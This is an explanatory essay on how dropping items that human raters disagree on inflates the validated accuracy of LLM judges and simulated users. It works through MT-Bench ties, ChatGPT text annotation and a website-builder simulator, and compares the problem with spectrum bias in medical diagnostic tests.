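# How discarding human disagreement inflates the validated accuracy of AI proxies

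## What is validated, and what happens when the human raters disagree

Developers of AI systems rely on people to test them, for example by marking a chatbot's bad answers or talking to an assistant as a customer would. This work is slow and expensive, so developers now give much of it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A model used in place of people is called a proxy. To check whether a proxy is good enough, developers compare it with human labels on a sample of cases and report how often the two match. But people often disagree about these cases, and the reported figure depends on how developers handle the disputed ones, which some drop before counting.

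### Two kinds of proxy

An evaluator, or "LLM judge", rates the outputs of another system. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to mark a test of how well AI agents remember long records of their own actions. An agent answers a question about the record, such as which object dropped out of view after a certain move. The judge, the model Qwen3-32B, receives the question, an answer key and the agent's answer, and outputs only "yes" or "no". The agent's accuracy is the share of its answers that got a "yes".

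A user simulator plays the person in a conversation with an assistant. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses one to test customer-service assistants. In one task, the simulating model is told to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The assistant never sees these instructions, so it has to learn what she wants from the conversation. It also has to follow the shop's rules and make the changes in the shop's database. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the assistant's messages contain the required sums. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets the simulated customer act as well as talk, for instance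 by restarting a broken phone. *tau3-bench* (2026), from Sierra, the company behind the original τ-bench, has 375 tasks in four domains.

Many decisions and research findings depend on these stand-ins. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation, benchmark scoring and automated red-teaming (machine-run attempts to provoke harmful output) as uses of judges, and notes that whoever validates a judge may not know how it will be used. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that researchers in medicine, psychology and social science also label their data with language models. A judge's errors can therefore pass into findings that have nothing to do with AI. Simulators are often used to decide whether an assistant is ready for real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real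 Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers also tune assistants against simulated users, and may tune them in the wrong direction if real users behave differently.

### How a validation works

Validation starts with a sample of items, ideally drawn at random from the material the proxy will be used on. For a judge, each item is one output to rate. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used 300 answers from a single model, fifty from each of six groups of tasks. Two or more people then label every item. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), which checks a judge that flags errors, the two human raters saw neither each other's labels nor the judge's, so those labels could not influence them. The developers use the human labels to form a reference label for each item. This label is the opinion of a few people and can be wrong. Finally, the developers run the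 proxy on the same items and count how often its labels match the reference labels.

For a user simulator, the items are tasks, and people play the customer to provide the comparison. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same assistant that the simulators face. Three separate groups covered the whole set, and after each conversation the participant answered questions about whether the task had succeeded and how the exchange had gone. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study on 18 retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both teams compare how often the assistant succeeds with people and with simulated customers on tasks of similar difficulty. They don't require a simulator to match any one person line by line, because two people with the same instruction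 will word their requests differently. Some simulators also rate the assistant afterwards, and Zhou and colleagues compared those ratings with human ratings of the same conversations, much as one would check a judge.

### The basic measures

Zhao and colleagues' check of their judge gives a convenient table of counts. "Correct" here is a verdict on the agent's answer.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
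|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 190 | 7 | 197 |
| Judge: incorrect | 15 | 88 | 103 |
| Total | 205 | 95 | 300 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge matches the reference label, here (190 + 88) / 300, or 92.7%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the judge labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative. If the reference labels are right, sensitivity is 190 / 205, or 92.7%, and specificity is 88 / 95, or 92.6%. Prevalence is the share of items that are positive, here 205 / 300, or 68%.

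Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence. The mix of right and wrong answers usually affects it, but hardly does in this table because sensitivity and specificity are almost equal. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% is 90% accurate when four in five answers are correct, but 75% accurate when one in five is. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular mix of items, and any rule that removes items can change that mix.

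The two error rates matter separately because they distort whatever the judge goes on to measure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If such a judge marks a system that is right half the time, it passes 45% of all answers correctly and another 15% wrongly, so the system appears to score 60%. A developer who knows both error rates can recover the true score of 50%, and the paper proposes estimating the rates from a human-labelled set for this purpose. But if the labelled set put the judge's specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects) at 85% instead of the true 70%, the developer's corrected score would still be 60%.

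Raw agreement has another weakness: some of it comes free. Bland (2015), in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, constructs a case in which one observer answers "no" to 80 questions out of 100 and a second answers "no" to everything. They agree 80% of the time, though the second observer has not looked at the questions. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

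κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two raters kept their overall proportions of yes and no but assigned them independently. Bland's two observers get a kappa of 0. For the judge in the table, pₑ = (197 × 205 + 103 × 95) / 300² = 0.557, and kappa is 0.83. Kappa has its own dependence on prevalence. By Bland's formula, two raters who are each right 90% of the time, and who err independently, reach a kappa of 0.64 when half the items are positive but only 0.39 when a tenth are. There are plenty of other measures (*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges in medicine, lists nine in common use), and every one of them, when it is used to validate a judge, needs something human to compare the judge with.

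### Four ways to treat a contested item

Suppose five people rate an answer, and three call it acceptable while two do not. The developers can take a majority vote, which makes the reference label "acceptable" and treats the 3–2 split like a unanimous verdict.

They can also adjudicate by bringing in another rater, often an expert, to settle the disagreement. With only two raters, a split has no majority, so some step like this is necessary. Zhao and colleagues use majority vote and call on a third annotator when they need one. A fixed rule can also settle disagreements. *Tiny Moves* counts an error as present only if both raters flag it, so every contested item stays in the count as "no error".

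Another option is to keep every label and compare the proxy with each rater. If three of five raters call an answer acceptable, a proxy that also calls it acceptable earns three fifths of a point. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) includes a score of this type, which averages the kappa between the judge and each of three people. Such a score reflects the raters' disagreement, but its maximum is below 100% and differs from task to task.

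The developers can instead drop the item. They then validate the proxy only on the agreed subset, the items to which all the raters gave the same label. A later section discusses studies that did this.

Researchers have a serious reason to drop items on which raters disagree. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, argue that hard cases "do not allow for a fair comparison", since nobody can determine their correct label. In their model, raters agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. Scoring a system against coin flips rewards luck, so two equally good systems can get noticeably different scores by chance alone. On this view, it is better to test on the items raters agree on, and to estimate how many of those are hard items on which the raters' guesses happened to match.

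I think that is right for their purpose, which was to compare algorithms on the well-understood part of a linguistic task. They say openly that they want to measure performance on the easy instances. The figure misleads when somebody reads it as performance on everything, because a judge in use also has to score the answers that would have split a human panel, and a support line has to serve customers whose requests are unclear. The argument also assumes there is no correct label to find. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman themselves contrast linguistics with medicine, where a true diagnosis presumably exists however hard it is to make.

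### Why the raters disagreed

Whether a disputed label can still serve as a standard depends on why the raters disagreed. One rater may have made a slip on an easy item, such as misreading a date or clicking the wrong button. The item may be hard but have a right answer, as when a question depends on one line deep in a long log that only one rater found. Or the item may have several reasonable answers, which Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy.

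They trace indeterminacy to missing context and to loose definitions. Zhao and colleagues' judge, for example, has to assess the "completeness" of an answer, and two careful people could disagree about whether an answer that leaves out a minor detail is complete. Context can also be missing from a simulated customer's instructions. Yao and colleagues found that if the instructions do not say how the customer prefers to pay, the customer may answer differently from one run to the next and leave the database in a different state. They rewrote their instructions until only one outcome was possible, but real customers' requests may allow more than one.

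Dropping contested items treats all these sources of disagreement alike, though their consequences differ. We learn little about an item from a random slip, so dropping items with such slips mostly reduces the sample size. Dropping hard items makes the test easier for people, and also for the proxy if it tends to err on the same items. Where several answers are reasonable, it is unclear what the proxy's "true accuracy" on the item would be.

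### Matching the truth and matching a person

An accuracy figure can measure how often the proxy is right or how often it gives the same label as a randomly chosen person, and the two can differ widely. Suppose each rater answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time. A proxy that is always right will match a randomly chosen rater on 85% of items. A score of 85% would therefore mean the proxy is perfect if the score measures agreement with a random rater, but wrong on about one item in seven if it measures correctness. Agreement can also be higher than correctness. If four in five people get a trick question wrong, a proxy that gives the popular answer will match a random person 80% of the time even though its answer is wrong.

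Calderon and colleagues explicitly compare the model with a person. They assume that no true labels are available, leave out each annotator in turn, and check item by item whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the person left out. The average result is the probability that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) explain in *AltRA-Test* why this comparison is useful. Individual people also depart from the majority label, so one cannot tell whether a model's score is good without knowing how a person would score. No comparison of this sort can detect a mistake that the model shares with the annotators.

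The truth is the natural target for many judges, but seldom for a user simulator, because there is no correct way for a simulated customer such as Mei Davis to behave. The target is instead the range of ways in which actual customers would act. A developer who looks only at items on which every rater agreed cannot tell which target they have measured, because a proxy that matches the reference label on those items also matches any randomly chosen rater.

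### The question in terms of inflation

The discarded share, d, is the fraction of items dropped because the raters disagreed. Inflation is the proxy's score on the agreed items minus its true accuracy on all the items it will be used on. In a hypothetical example, raters disagree on 200 of a representative 1,000 items, so d is 0.2, and the proxy is right on 95% of the agreed items and 70% of the contested ones. Its developers report 95%, but its true accuracy is (760 + 140) / 1,000, or 90%, so the inflation is 5 percentage points. If the proxy were also right on 95% of the contested items, the inflation would be zero for any value of d.

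If the agreed labels are right, the inflation equals d, the share of items discarded, multiplied by the gap between the proxy's accuracy on agreed items and its accuracy on contested ones. The developers know d but not the gap, because they discarded the items they needed to measure it. The agreed labels may also be wrong. When two raters and the proxy all give the same wrong answer, the developers count it as a success, which inflates the score further.

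## Studies that validated a proxy only on agreed items

Readers of such a validation have the same problem as those developers, and may not learn what share of the items was discarded either. Two papers from 2023 and one from 2026 contain enough figures to calculate how much their scores could change if the discarded items were included, but three papers are too few to show how common the practice is.

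### A simulated customer for a website builder

People who cannot program now ask AI systems for software in a sentence or two, and often don't know enough to specify the rest. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhou and colleagues who studied τ-bench) presents a system that gets the details from them by breaking the job into a tree of small decisions and asking closed questions about each. For example, a customer who wants a website-monitoring tool chooses between "quiet", "balanced" and "sensitive" alerts. Customers can also reply "DontCare" or "DontKnow". The system then writes a requirements document, and an AI judge counts how many of the customer's intended requirements it contains.

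The team used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to play the customer. The model receives a full description of an existing website, which serves as the customer's hidden intention, along with a vague opening request and an instruction to behave like a non-expert. The team also tried Claude models and GPT-5, but these did not play a non-expert who says "DontCare" or "DontKnow".

Much of the paper's evidence depends on this simulator. The main result, an improvement of up to 54% over ordinary conversation, comes from simulated customers on 37 test cases. The test with a real user, one hired non-expert on ten cases, showed the same upward trend as the conversation went on. The team also trained its question-asking model against a simulated customer, this one a smaller model they had fine-tuned for speed. One of the training rewards depends only on how rarely the simulated customer answers "DontCare".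 If real customers care about different things, this reward trains the system to ask the wrong questions.

To check the simulators, the team collected 272 unfinished dialogues. Human annotators read the hidden intention and the dialogue so far, then gave the customer's next reply, and the simulators did the same. The replies are choices or rankings, so it is easy to see whether two match. The annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. The team used the "agreed parts" as the gold standard and reported 67.7% agreement for DeepSeek-R1 and 70.7% for the fine-tuned model.

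The appendix does not specify the number of annotators or what the simulators' scores are percentages of. None of the three figures corresponds to a whole number of dialogues out of 272 (72.2% would be 196.4). The team may have averaged over several pairs of annotators, or they may have compared single answers, since one message from the system can contain several questions, and in one published example the customer answers three of them in a single line.

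If DeepSeek-R1's 67.7% is a share of the agreed parts, the simulator was wrong on almost a third of the questions that people found clear. If the score is instead the number of matches on agreed parts divided by the number of all parts, the highest possible score was 72.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 was right on 94% of the agreed parts (67.7 / 72.2). The calculations below treat each part as an item and assume that the score is a share of the agreed parts, which seems the more natural reading.

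### How far the missing items can move a score

Let *a* be the proxy's score on the agreed items, *c* its score on the contested items and *d* the discarded share. Its accuracy on all the validation items is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − d) × a + d × c

The unknown *c* lies between 0 and 1, so overall accuracy can vary by at most *d*, from (1 − d) × a if the proxy is wrong on every contested item to (1 − d) × a + d if it is right on all of them.

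For DeepSeek-R1, *a* is 0.677 and *d* is 0.278. Its overall accuracy is therefore at least 0.722 × 0.677, or 48.9%, and at most 27.8 points higher, or 76.7%. The fine-tuned simulator's accuracy is between 51.0% and 78.8%. Because the two ranges overlap almost completely, the fine-tuned simulator's three-point lead on the agreed parts is not enough to show which simulator is better overall. DeepSeek-R1 would be more accurate overall if it scored about eight points higher than the fine-tuned simulator on the contested parts.

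DeepSeek-R1's true accuracy could be up to 18.8 points below the reported 67.7%, but at most 9.0 points above it. This imbalance grows with the score. If a proxy scores 95% after its developers drop a fifth of the items, its true accuracy could be up to 19 points lower, at 76%, but at most one point higher, at 96%.

The proxy's true accuracy is unlikely to be at either limit. If each contested item has two possible labels, a proxy that guessed would get about half of them right, so a proxy would have to pick the wrong label systematically to miss them all. The true figure depends mostly on whether the proxy makes errors on the items that people find hard, which a later section discusses.

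The formula also assumes that the agreed labels are right and that every contested item has a right answer. The second assumption is doubtful for a simulated customer. A description of a monitoring website, for example, may not settle whether its owner wants quiet or balanced alerts. The same problem could arise in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which tests an assistant that decides when an ambiguous request is worth a clarifying question. A language model that knows the user's true intention supplies the answers. Such an assistant asks about whatever the request left open. If the stated intention leaves the same point open, human annotators would probably disagree on the answer, and testing a simulator only on agreed items would reveal little about how well it handles that question.

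### What a person would have scored

The appendix lists 72.2% for people and 67.7% and 70.7% for the two simulators, but these figures do not measure the same thing. The 72.2% is how often the annotators matched each other across all items, including those they disagreed on. If the simulators' scores cover only the agreed items, the annotators would score 100% on those items, because an answer counts as agreed only if they all gave it. The better simulator would then be about 29 points behind them, rather than the 1.5 points between the listed figures.

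A score of 100% is too strict a standard, because the annotators' own answers determined which parts counted as agreed. A new annotator would make some mistakes and score lower. The fairest human baseline for an agreed subset is the score of an annotator whose labels did not help define it.

Another way to make the comparison fair is to score the proxy on all the items, by its agreement with a randomly chosen rater. This is simple to work out if there are two raters and two possible labels. On a contested item, one rater said "yes" and the other said "no". Whatever the proxy says, it matches exactly one of them, so it earns half a point on average. Hence:

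agreement with a random rater = (1 − d) × a + d / 2

In the previous section's example, the raters disagreed on 200 of 1,000 items and the proxy was right on 95% of the agreed ones. Its agreement with a random rater is 76% + 10%, or 86%. That figure would be the same whether the proxy was right on 70% of the contested items or on none of them, because either answer matches one of the two raters. Developers who keep the contested items but average over two raters learn nothing about how the proxy handles them. To find out, they need at least one more label per contested item. With three raters and a 2–1 split, the proxy scores two thirds of a point if it matches the majority and one third if it matches the minority, so the score depends on its answer.

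This measure is also generous to the proxy when it serves as a comparison with people. On a contested item the two raters fail to match each other, so they earn nothing, while the proxy still earns its half point. In the same example the raters agree with each other 80% of the time, but a proxy that was right on all the agreed items would agree with a random rater 90% of the time. To draw level with the raters, a proxy only needs a score on the agreed items of

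a = 1 − d / (2 × (1 − d))

which is 87.5% when *d* is 0.2. Such a proxy agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, and yet it is wrong on one in eight of the items that both people found clear.

The simulated customer's questions often have more than two possible answers, so when two annotators disagree, the simulator earns half a point if it matches one of them and nothing if it matches neither. If there were two annotators, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with a randomly chosen one between 48.9% and 62.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so between 51.0% and 64.9% of the time. The comparable figure for people is 72.2%, so the fine-tuned model was more than seven points short of a person even if it earned every half point.

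### ChatGPT as a labeller of political texts

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) was an early and influential study of whether language models could take over the labelling of texts from paid workers. It used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. The tasks ranged from deciding whether a text was relevant to the topic, with two possible labels, to choosing among fourteen ways of framing a policy issue. Two trained political science students labelled each text, as did two crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and ChatGPT (the model gpt-3.5-turbo), all with the same written instructions.

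Accuracy was measured against the two students' labels, and only on texts where both students agreed. They agreed on 79% of texts on average across the tasks, so about a fifth were excluded. On the remaining texts, ChatGPT's accuracy in the relevance tasks was 83% for tweets by members of the US Congress, 81% for news articles, 70% for older tweets about content moderation and 59% for tweets from January 2023. Across all tasks, it was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers.

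If we apply the average discarded share of 21% to the relevance tasks, the 83% becomes 66% to 87%, and the 59% becomes 47% to 68%. These ranges are approximate because each task's discarded share will differ somewhat from the average. The half-point rule also applies here because there are two labels. ChatGPT would agree with a randomly chosen student on about 76% of the Congress tweets, and would have needed to score about 87% on the agreed ones to match the students' agreement with each other.

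The comparison with crowd workers is much safer than the accuracy figures. Gilardi and colleagues scored ChatGPT and the crowd workers on the same agreed texts, so the selection affected both. ChatGPT's lead of 25 points on 79% of the texts is worth about 20 points overall. The contested texts could cancel that lead only if the crowd workers were right on practically all of them and ChatGPT on practically none. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds despite the excluded texts, but the accuracy figures are not a reliable guide to how many errors to expect in a set of ChatGPT labels. The number of errors matters because Gilardi and colleagues suggest that, at a third of a cent per label, researchers might use the model to annotate entire samples, which would include the texts that divided the students.

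Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT would have done worse on the contested texts. It was more accurate in tasks where the students agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.46, and the paper presents this as a sign that it does better on easier tasks. The correlation appears even with the contested texts removed, which suggests that dropping them did not remove all of a task's difficulty. But it compares whole tasks, which also differ in their number of labels, and both students and models have more ways to differ with fourteen labels than with two. A later section covers comparisons of single items by how much people agreed on them, which are more informative.

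The paper also reports that two runs of ChatGPT agreed with each other more often than the students did. The runs gave the same label to 91% of texts, or 97% at a setting that makes the output less random. These figures measure consistency, and a model that always made the same mistake would score 100%, so they cannot show how accurate ChatGPT was on the contested texts that were left out.

### GPT-4 and the tied votes

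*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the use of AI judges. Its main finding was that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other. That figure excludes ties, which are a different kind of difficult item.

In both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, judges compare two chatbots' answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The researchers sampled another 3,000 votes from it. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. If its verdict changed with the order,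 the researchers counted it as a tie.

Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement twice, once with all votes and once with only the comparisons where neither side declared a tie. Their tables give both results and the number of votes, so readers can easily calculate the share of votes excluded.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties (votes) | Agreement without ties (votes) | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
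| MT-Bench, first question: GPT-4 and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) | 36% |
| MT-Bench, first question: two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) | 34% |
| MT-Bench, second question: GPT-4 and a person | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) | 35% |
| MT-Bench, second question: two people | 67% (707) | 82% (474) | 33% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and a person | 64% (3,066) | 87% (1,944) | 37% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-3.5 and a person | 54% (3,061) | 83% (1,567) | 49% |
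| Chatbot Arena: Claude and a person | 53% (3,062) | 84% (1,475) | 52% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% | |

Chance explains some of the rise from 66% to 85%, but not most of it. Two judges choosing at random match a third of the time with three verdicts and half the time with two. If we correct for chance as kappa does, GPT-4's agreement on the first question still rises from 0.49 to 0.70.

The paper gives both scores, so we can calculate agreement on the dropped votes, which is rarely possible. Agreement was 66% across all votes and 85% on the 64% that were kept, so it must have been about 32% on the rest. In each dropped vote, GPT-4, the human voter or both had declared a tie, so the two agreed only when both had. Overall, GPT-4 and the human voters disagreed on about 457 of the 1,343 votes. The 85% figure leaves out roughly 330 of these disagreements because they involved a tie.

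Dropping ties has a similar effect to dropping contested items, because close comparisons produce the ties. It does keep comparisons in which GPT-4 and the person preferred different answers, and it removes some that both judged to be ties. Without ties, agreement ranged from 70% for pairs of chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for pairs in which one was far better. A developer comparing two versions of a model is likely to see agreement near the lower end of that range.

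The filter also depends on the judge's weaknesses, which makes it riskier than a filter based on human labels alone. In a test with two similar answers to each question, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude 24%. Every reversal counts as a tie, so the calculation without ties leaves it out. On Chatbot Arena, reversals and ordinary ties removed about half of the votes for GPT-3.5 and Claude, and 37% for GPT-4. GPT-4 leads the other two judges by ten and eleven points when all votes are included, but by four and three without ties. Zheng and colleagues notice this and conclude that GPT-4 gives a definite verdict more often, while the others also do well when they give one. That is accurate, but the figures with ties are more relevant to a user who needs a verdict on every comparison.

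GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is also higher than the 81% agreement between two people, and the paper presents this as a sign that GPT-4's judgements are close to the majority's. The half-point rule offers a more modest explanation. If two people vote on each pair of answers and agree 81% of the time, a judge only has to match them on 88% of the pairs they agree on to reach 81% agreement with them. The paper's appendix warns of the same effect, using three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge who votes A agrees with two of the three people.

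As a better standard, the team calculated how often individual people agree with the majority of the human votes, which is the most any judge could achieve. For the first question, this ceiling is 90% without ties and 81% with them. The half-point rule, which assumes two voters per pair of answers, gives almost the same numbers: 81% plus half of the remaining 19% is 90.5%, and 63% plus half of the remaining 37% is 81.5%. GPT-4 is thus about five points below the ceiling when ties are left out and about fifteen points below it when all the votes are used.

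The team also asked people to reconsider votes that differed from GPT-4's. The website showed them GPT-4's reasoning, under a notice that it disagreed with their choice. They could call the reasoning wrong, call it reasonable and keep their vote, or call it reasonable and change their vote. People found GPT-4's judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, which suggests that many of the disagreements concerned close calls or human oversights. But the procedure could raise agreement and not lower it, because nobody had to reconsider a vote that matched GPT-4's, although some of those matches must have been shared mistakes. If the team had changed the votes that people were willing to change, agreement excluding ties would have risen from 85% to about 90%. Medical researchers know this problem from studies that recheck only the disagreements between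 two tests, which the next section describes.

The judges in this study are from 2023, and current models are far more capable. The problem with the filter still applies to any judge that may declare a tie, because two judges that drop different comparisons are scored on different sets of items.

### Filters that act before the sample exists

Sometimes researchers keep only agreed items while building a benchmark, and a later validation cannot reveal this selection. For *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wanted real messages that lead chatbots into harmful social behaviour, such as flattering users or posing as a human. They had three language models screen more than a million English conversations with ChatGPT in turn, from the cheapest model to the most capable. They kept a user's message only if all three models found a violation in ChatGPT's original reply. This left 1,047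 candidates, which the team cut to 322 by removing duplicates and unsuitable messages. They then added 647 rewritten messages.

Most of the discarded conversations contained nothing of interest, so the screening made sense as a search method. But it also removed messages on which the three models disagreed, and anyone who calculates a discarded share from the finished benchmark will miss them. It is hard to say how much this matters for a judge's accuracy, because the benchmark has new chatbots reply to the surviving messages, and some of those replies will be borderline. The ranking of the chatbots hardly changes when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces the usual judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the last of the three screening models. As with ChatGPT and the crowd workers, a comparison between systems is likely to hold even if the filter distorts the rates themselves.

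### Validations that kept the contested items

Some recent validations keep every item. Zhao and colleagues brought in a third annotator when the first two disagreed, so their judge's 92.7% accuracy covers all 300 answers and involves no unknown *c*. But it depends on the third annotator's decisions, which may be wrong on the hardest answers. The paper also doesn't report how often the first two annotators disagreed, so we cannot tell whether 92.7% is better or worse than a person would do, or how much higher the score would have been on the agreed answers alone.

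The team also compared the judge's verdicts on the same 300 answers with those of four other models and found agreement of 84.7% to 92.8%. Zhou, Xi and colleagues relied more heavily on agreement between models to validate the judge that scores their requirements documents. They report that three models agreed with one another 87% to 90% of the time on 80 tasks, and that human annotators found only 0.5% of the scoring criteria unreasonable. The annotators checked the criteria, not the judge's verdicts. Agreement between models cannot replace a comparison with people, because models may make the same mistakes, perhaps most often on the items that people find difficult.

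*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which models look for formulas that explain scientific data. AI judges decide whether a formula that a model wrote from memory matches a published one, and whether a proposed formula respects scientific constraints. They also rate, on a five-step scale, how much of a hidden formula's structure a model has recovered.

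The team drew 135 items for each job, 15 from each of nine models, and spread them evenly over the judge's possible scores so that borderline cases were well represented. Five experts labelled every item without seeing the judge's score or the model's name. The team used their majority label as the reference, or the median when there was no majority, so it didn't have to drop any items. It also calculated how well each pair of experts agreed.

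| Judge's job | Exact agreement with the experts' joint label | Kappa, judge and joint label | Kappa, pairs of experts (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a published formula | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) |
| Scientific constraints | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |
| Recovered structure | 66.7% | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) |

The last row shows the value of a human baseline from the same items. Its exact agreement of 66.7% is lower than the other two figures, but there are five possible scores, and 98.5% of the judge's scores were within one step of the experts' label. The kappa in this row gives partial credit for near misses, and by that measure the experts agreed with each other no better than the judge agreed with them. In the row on scientific constraints, the judge reached 92%, but its kappa only matched that of the pair of experts who agreed least. Without the right-hand column,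 a reader would probably have worried about the judge in the last row instead of this one.

The comparison still slightly favours the judge. Its kappa measures agreement with the joint label of five people, which is steadier than any one person's label, while the experts' figures compare one person with another. The judge's agreement with individual experts is a fairer comparison, and in the paper that kappa ranges from 0.66 to 0.88. Pairs of experts range from 0.62 to 0.91 across the three jobs, so the judge still seems roughly as reliable as an expert.

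Huang, Liu and colleagues also point out that their sample has a different mix of items from the benchmark. They took equal numbers from each level of the judge's scores, so rare scores count for more than they would in ordinary use, and the agreement rates do not estimate the judge's average accuracy on the benchmark. A reader can correct for this by weighting each level by how often it occurs, because the sample includes every level, but weighting cannot correct for contested items that were never scored.

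## Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have studied the effect of leaving out hard cases since at least 1978, when David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein tried to explain why promising new tests often failed in ordinary practice. They argued that the studies had included too narrow a range of people. A test tried on plainly sick patients and plainly healthy volunteers only has to distinguish two very different groups. Doctors then use it on people with mild or early disease and on people whose symptoms have another cause.

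*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical pregnancy test. At an antenatal clinic, nearly every woman is either certainly pregnant or accompanying a friend or relative who is. The test would look more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the very early stages of pregnancy.

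### Why errors gather near the cut-off

Many diagnoses depend on whether some quantity reaches a cut-off. A person has diabetes, for example, if their fasting blood glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A doctor sees only a measurement of the true value, with some error. An error of 0.5 mmol/L can change the diagnosis of someone whose true value is 6.8, but not of someone at 4 or 12. A test's accuracy therefore depends on what proportion of the people tested are close to the cut-off.

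Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people have the disease. In the first, the values form a single bell curve, so many people are near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the values form two separate humps, as they might if researchers recruited patients from a hospital and healthy controls from the community. Sensitivity there was 98% and specificity 99%.

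Such differences can change how a doctor should treat a patient. In another of their examples, a family doctor considers a test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of his patients with coughs and colds have. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic and found sensitivity and specificity of 97%. If those figures are right, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of having a bacterial infection. A second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which makes the chance only 50%.

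The same reasoning applies to an AI judge if the answers it grades range from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable. Human raters are most likely to disagree about answers near the dividing line, where a judge is also likely to make mistakes. Keeping only the items that raters agree on therefore changes the distribution of answers from something like the single bell curve to something more like the two humps.

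### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

A spectrum effect is a difference in a test's accuracy between groups of people. Spectrum bias arises when a study's mix of people leads it to misstate the test's accuracy for the population in which doctors will use it. A study of severe cases can report the correct accuracy for those cases, and the bias appears only when somebody applies that figure to everyone. Similarly, an AI judge that is right on 95% of the items human raters agree on and 70% of the items they disagree on shows a spectrum effect. A developer who reports 95% as the judge's accuracy on all items introduces spectrum bias.

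The literature does not use the terms "spectrum effect" and "spectrum bias" consistently. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because the variation is a natural property of tests. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, use "bias" only when the difference between groups changes the likelihood ratios, which express how far a test result should shift the odds of disease. They concede that "bias" more often means a fault in a study's design.

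Their data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear show how large a spectrum effect can be. Among women attending for routine screening, the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women whose earlier smears had been abnormal, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 60%. When two pathologists reread the smears without knowing the women's histories, and settled their disagreements, specificity in the second group was 77%. The original readers had apparently been readier to see disease in women they knew to be at risk, which would explain part of the difference between the groups. A judge that sees which system wrote an answer might be influenced in a similar way.

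### An antibody test with the borderline cases removed

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, removed the borderline cases from a population sample to see how this affected the results. Developers of the first COVID-19 antibody tests had little choice about whose blood they used. They used samples stored before the pandemic as negatives and samples from patients with confirmed infections as positives. Most of these patients had symptoms, and some had been in hospital. People with few or no symptoms were largely missing.

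The team studied a random sample of residents of Tirschenreuth, a German district with a severe first wave. Of the 4,185 people with complete data, 432 were positive on at least one of three antibody tests. The team had enough blood from 430 of them, and added 426 people of similar age and sex who were negative on all three. It then weighted the results of these 856 people to represent the whole sample.

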